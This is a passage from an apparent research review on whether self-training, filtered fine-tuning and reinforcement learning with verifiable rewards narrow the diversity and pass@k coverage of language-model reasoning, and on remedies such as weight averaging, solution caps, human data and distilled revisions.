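(This assumes that the two methods diverge at a single token.) Greedy decoding is the extreme case and would drop the rarer method in the first round. The pass rate on this problem stays at 100%, so coverage on it doesn't fall. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so it may now try the rarer method less often on another problem that only that method solves.

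Training on small samples loses methods by chance, even at temperature 1. If a round keeps n accepted solutions to a problem and the model fits them exactly, the chance that two new solutions use different methods shrinks by a fraction 1/n on average. This is a 10% loss per round with ten solutions, while keeping only one solution removes all variety on that problem in a single round.

Keeping only the highest-scoring answer can reduce diversity even more. If a reward model always scores the common method slightly higher, the top-scoring of ten samples will almost never use the rarer one.

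The remaining cause is overtraining. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for ten passes over a set of rephrased mathematics problems. Pass@1 on GSM8K kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. The model's final answers, sequences of operations and text all became less varied. The training solutions came from an existing dataset, so low-temperature sampling from the model itself can't explain the loss. The researchers compare it to the well-known overconfidence of large networks, in which training keeps raising the probability of the most likely output after the network already fits the data.

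They also prove that chance alone can eliminate good options in online reinforcement learning. In their simplified setting, a model chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. Under REINFORCE, or a simplified GRPO, the model almost surely ends up always choosing the same good option. An option that happens to earn a reward early becomes more likely to be chosen, and so to be rewarded again. With REINFORCE, a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this and keeps the good options in their original proportions, but it can't add variety that the starting model lacked.

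### Variety under filtered fine-tuning

Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM, the filtered loop on MATH and APPS, raised pass@k at every k they measured. Part of this gain may come from the test settings, because they collected training data at temperature 0.7 but compared the models at 1.0. A model that had only learned to imitate its own samples at 0.7 would behave at 1.0 roughly as the base model does at 0.7, and so would make fewer random slips than the base model at 1.0. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

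Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They fine-tuned models on a dataset's own solutions, then ran up to four more rounds, each training the previous round's model on its own correct answers. They sampled 50 answers per problem at temperature 0.75. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by about 7 points to 68.9%, while distinct n-grams, variety of meaning and the share of distinct equations all fell among both correct and incorrect answers.

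The share of distinct equations among right answers may have fallen partly because a more accurate model writes more right answers to each problem, and more of the equations in a larger set are repeats. But the loss of variety looks real, because the share also fell among wrong answers, where it should have risen as accuracy improved and the set shrank.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the later models had learned to solve new problems. They took the test problems that a later model solved and the first model failed, and let the first model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds mostly made the model better at choosing among answers it could already produce. This is weak evidence on CommonsenseQA, where 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one, but it is more convincing on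 mathematics and code.

The training also hurt generalization, as accuracy on algebra problems from MATH fell after rounds of filtered fine-tuning on GSM8K. A variant trained on pairs of right and wrong answers improved on the algebra problems overall, but the gap between its accuracy on the easiest and hardest levels widened. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost variety may be the cause, but did not test this. In contrast, Singh and colleagues' MATH-trained model improved on GSM8K. They tested transfer from harder problems to easier ones and restarted each round from the base model, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

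### Do base models overtake trained ones?

The sharpest dispute is about online training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) with the models they started from, on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models had higher pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) when k was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

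Lucky guesses might explain this pattern, since a wrong argument is more likely to reach the right number at least once in 256 attempts than in one. The researchers therefore read the solutions to GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the harder AIME problems, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. The same pattern appeared on programming problems, where guessing is nearly impossible, although weak tests can accept wrong programs.

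Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model could already produce all the reasoning that the trained model uses. Their evidence is weaker here. They found that the base model gives the trained model's solutions a high probability per token, but they checked only two AIME problems.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) disputes that diversity collapses. It compares reinforcement-trained models with their starting models on pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, and reports that pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose after training. Where they fell, pass@1 tended to fall too, which suggests that the model got worse overall rather than lost variety.

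These results are compatible because problems the model rarely solves add little to a score measured with ten attempts per problem. For example, training might raise the single-attempt pass rate from 10% to 60% on half of the problems and lower it from 1% to 0.1% on the other half.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 37% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 61% |

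A test that stops at ten attempts shows only improvement. "Losing" a problem can mean that the model needs more attempts to solve it. In the example, the trained model can still solve the hard half, but it needs about ten times as many attempts. Users who get a single answer benefit from the change, but a loop that draws 32 samples per problem will find fewer hard-problem solutions to train on.

Later results on agent tasks are evidence against the claim that online training generally narrows coverage. In 2026, Ge and colleagues used GRPO as a baseline in their experiments on Counterfactual Distillation, the method that distils revised decisions. They report higher pass@128 after GRPO training in all ten comparisons with the untrained model. On Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 43.8% to 68.0%. On CodeContests, Qwen2.5-72B rose only from 33.9% to 37.0%, and that advantage might well disappear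 with more attempts.

Agent tasks may differ because the base model has so much to learn about the environment. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B bought the right product in WebShop in 0.05% of attempts and succeeded within 128 attempts on 5.2% of the tasks, so nearly any successful training would widen its coverage. A base model that already reaches the right answer to most mathematics problems within a few hundred attempts has much less coverage to gain and more to lose. Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over several turns might overcome the limit they found.

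### What explains the disagreement

Much of the conflict arises because Singh and colleagues measured coverage, while Wu and colleagues measured wording and equations. A model can write more uniform solutions and still solve more problems, so both findings could hold for the same model.

The loss of diversity probably also depends on the number of rounds, as the earlier contrast between three rounds on GSM8K and nine on MATH suggested. In the temperature example, too, the loss appears late, because the ratio between methods grows slowly at first and then very fast.

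The studies also started from different models. ReST-EM first sampled from a base model that had not been trained on these problems. Wu and colleagues started with supervised training on the dataset's solutions, and Dang and colleagues found that such training can reduce variety by itself. Some of the apparent loss of variety from the loop may therefore have happened before the loop began.

Sampling temperature explains only part of the loss of diversity. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, and pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Flatter token probabilities evidently don't bring back lines of reasoning that training has made rare.

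### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of solutions per problem. Singh and colleagues say that their cap of ten ensures diversity in the training data and guards against overfitting on easy problems, but they report no run without it. A cap can't protect the rarer of two methods, because ten solutions chosen at random have, on average, the same mix of methods as the full set and are more likely to miss the rarer one by chance.

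In ReST-EM, restarting from the base model improved transfer to a second programming test, but the experiment did not measure diversity. A restart changes nothing in the temperature example, because the data that the fresh model trains on has already narrowed. Restarting should help more against overtraining, which accumulates in the weights.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects distinct solutions, which directly addresses the loss of methods because the two pencil methods return to a 1:1 ratio whenever both appear in a round. But a rare flawed solution with a right answer also gets as much weight as a common sound one. The original experiments measured accuracy, not coverage, so they don't show whether selecting distinct solutions keeps more problems solvable.

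Human data can keep a method from vanishing. Suppose a tenth of each round's data in the temperature example is human solutions, split evenly between the two methods. The ratio after three rounds is then about 3.9:1 instead of 7.5:1, and the rarer method's share never falls below about 7%.

The experimental support comes from a different setting. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) trained small language models for ten rounds on their own continuations of encyclopedia text, with no check on correctness. The models became worse at predicting human text. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round slowed this decline. Dividing the data among several models, which then trained on their pooled output, had a larger effect. But this measure does not test whether models solve problems correctly or in varied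 ways.

Weight averaging is the best supported of these remedies. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of the model after one pass through the fine-tuning data with its weights from late in training. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late model and a higher pass@k than the early one. On MATH problems, it scored 5 to 7 points higher than the late model when a majority vote or a reward model chose among many samples. It also improved faster than either the early or the late model when trained further with GRPO.

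Raising the temperature of the late model didn't achieve the same result, because it improved pass@k but lowered pass@1. Standard sampling methods also waste many attempts on repeated answers. Dang and colleagues estimate that Gemma's best pass@4 on GSM8K would rise from 67% to 83% if its four most probable answers were used instead of four random samples. Most of their experiments used models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters and solutions from existing datasets, so averaging still needs to be tested over several rounds of training on a model's own solutions.

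A KL penalty, by contrast, did worse in practice than the theorem suggests. When Yue and colleagues added a weak penalty to GRPO, pass@1 was about the same but pass@128 was much lower. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

Another proposal filters text by how much it repeats itself. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, uses an estimate of *entropy rate*, the average amount of new information per word. At each position i in a document of n words, a program finds the length Λ_i of the shortest phrase starting there that has not appeared earlier. The estimate is

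H = n log₂ n / Σ_i Λ_i

Repetitive text has long matches and therefore a low H. The calculation needs no language model and takes under 10 milliseconds per document.

Mitchell fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on its own long articles for six rounds, keeping 40 of 80 articles each round. Keeping the articles with the highest H gave 42% more distinct three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary and 19% less repetition than selecting articles at random. A filter based on the model's own uncertainty did not significantly improve any of these measures.

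The benefit was limited to wording. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell from 72.9% to about 65% with every filter, and scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not differ between filters. The loop did not check whether answers were correct. The filter might even be harmful for mathematics, where clear solutions often repeat the same quantities and phrases, so it would at least need to be combined with an answer check.

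### Do distilled revisions widen coverage?

Filtering can only select among answers the generator produces, but revision can use feedback from outside the generator. Ge and colleagues claim that distilling revised decisions widens the range of problems a model can solve. In all ten of their comparisons, the model with distilled revisions had a pass@128 2 to 11 points higher than the GRPO model it started from. It also received extra training, so a fairer comparison is with a model that received more GRPO instead, which they report for Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks.

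| Training | WebShop pass@128 | Sokoban pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.4% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, then distilled revisions | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Longer GRPO | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| Longer GRPO with cycles of distilled revisions | 91.0% | 81.2% |

Additional training with GRPO alone closes most of the gap, leaving an advantage of 0.6 points on WebShop and 3.2 on Sokoban. The version that alternates the two methods still leads by 2.4 points on WebShop and 6 on Sokoban, though its revision cycles also add computation. The claim therefore has some support, but the comparison with the original GRPO model exaggerates the effect.

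A higher pass@128 also doesn't prove that the model can solve tasks it never could before. If distillation raises a task's pass rate from 0.2% to 2%, its pass@128 rises from 23% to 92%, even though the model could already solve the task occasionally. The increase still helps expert iteration, because a round of 32 samples would now find a solution about half the time instead of 6%.

Distillation from a stronger model gives clearer evidence that outside information can widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k, unlike the version trained by RLVR. A revision carries less new information than a stronger model's answer, since the same model writes it with the help of feedback. The gain from revisions should therefore depend on how much the feedback adds and whether it applies beyond the task that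 produced it. One result suggests that it sometimes does. GRPO on CodeContests lowered Llama3-70B's score by 4.2 points on MBPP, which was not part of the training, while the model trained on distilled revisions scored above the original model.
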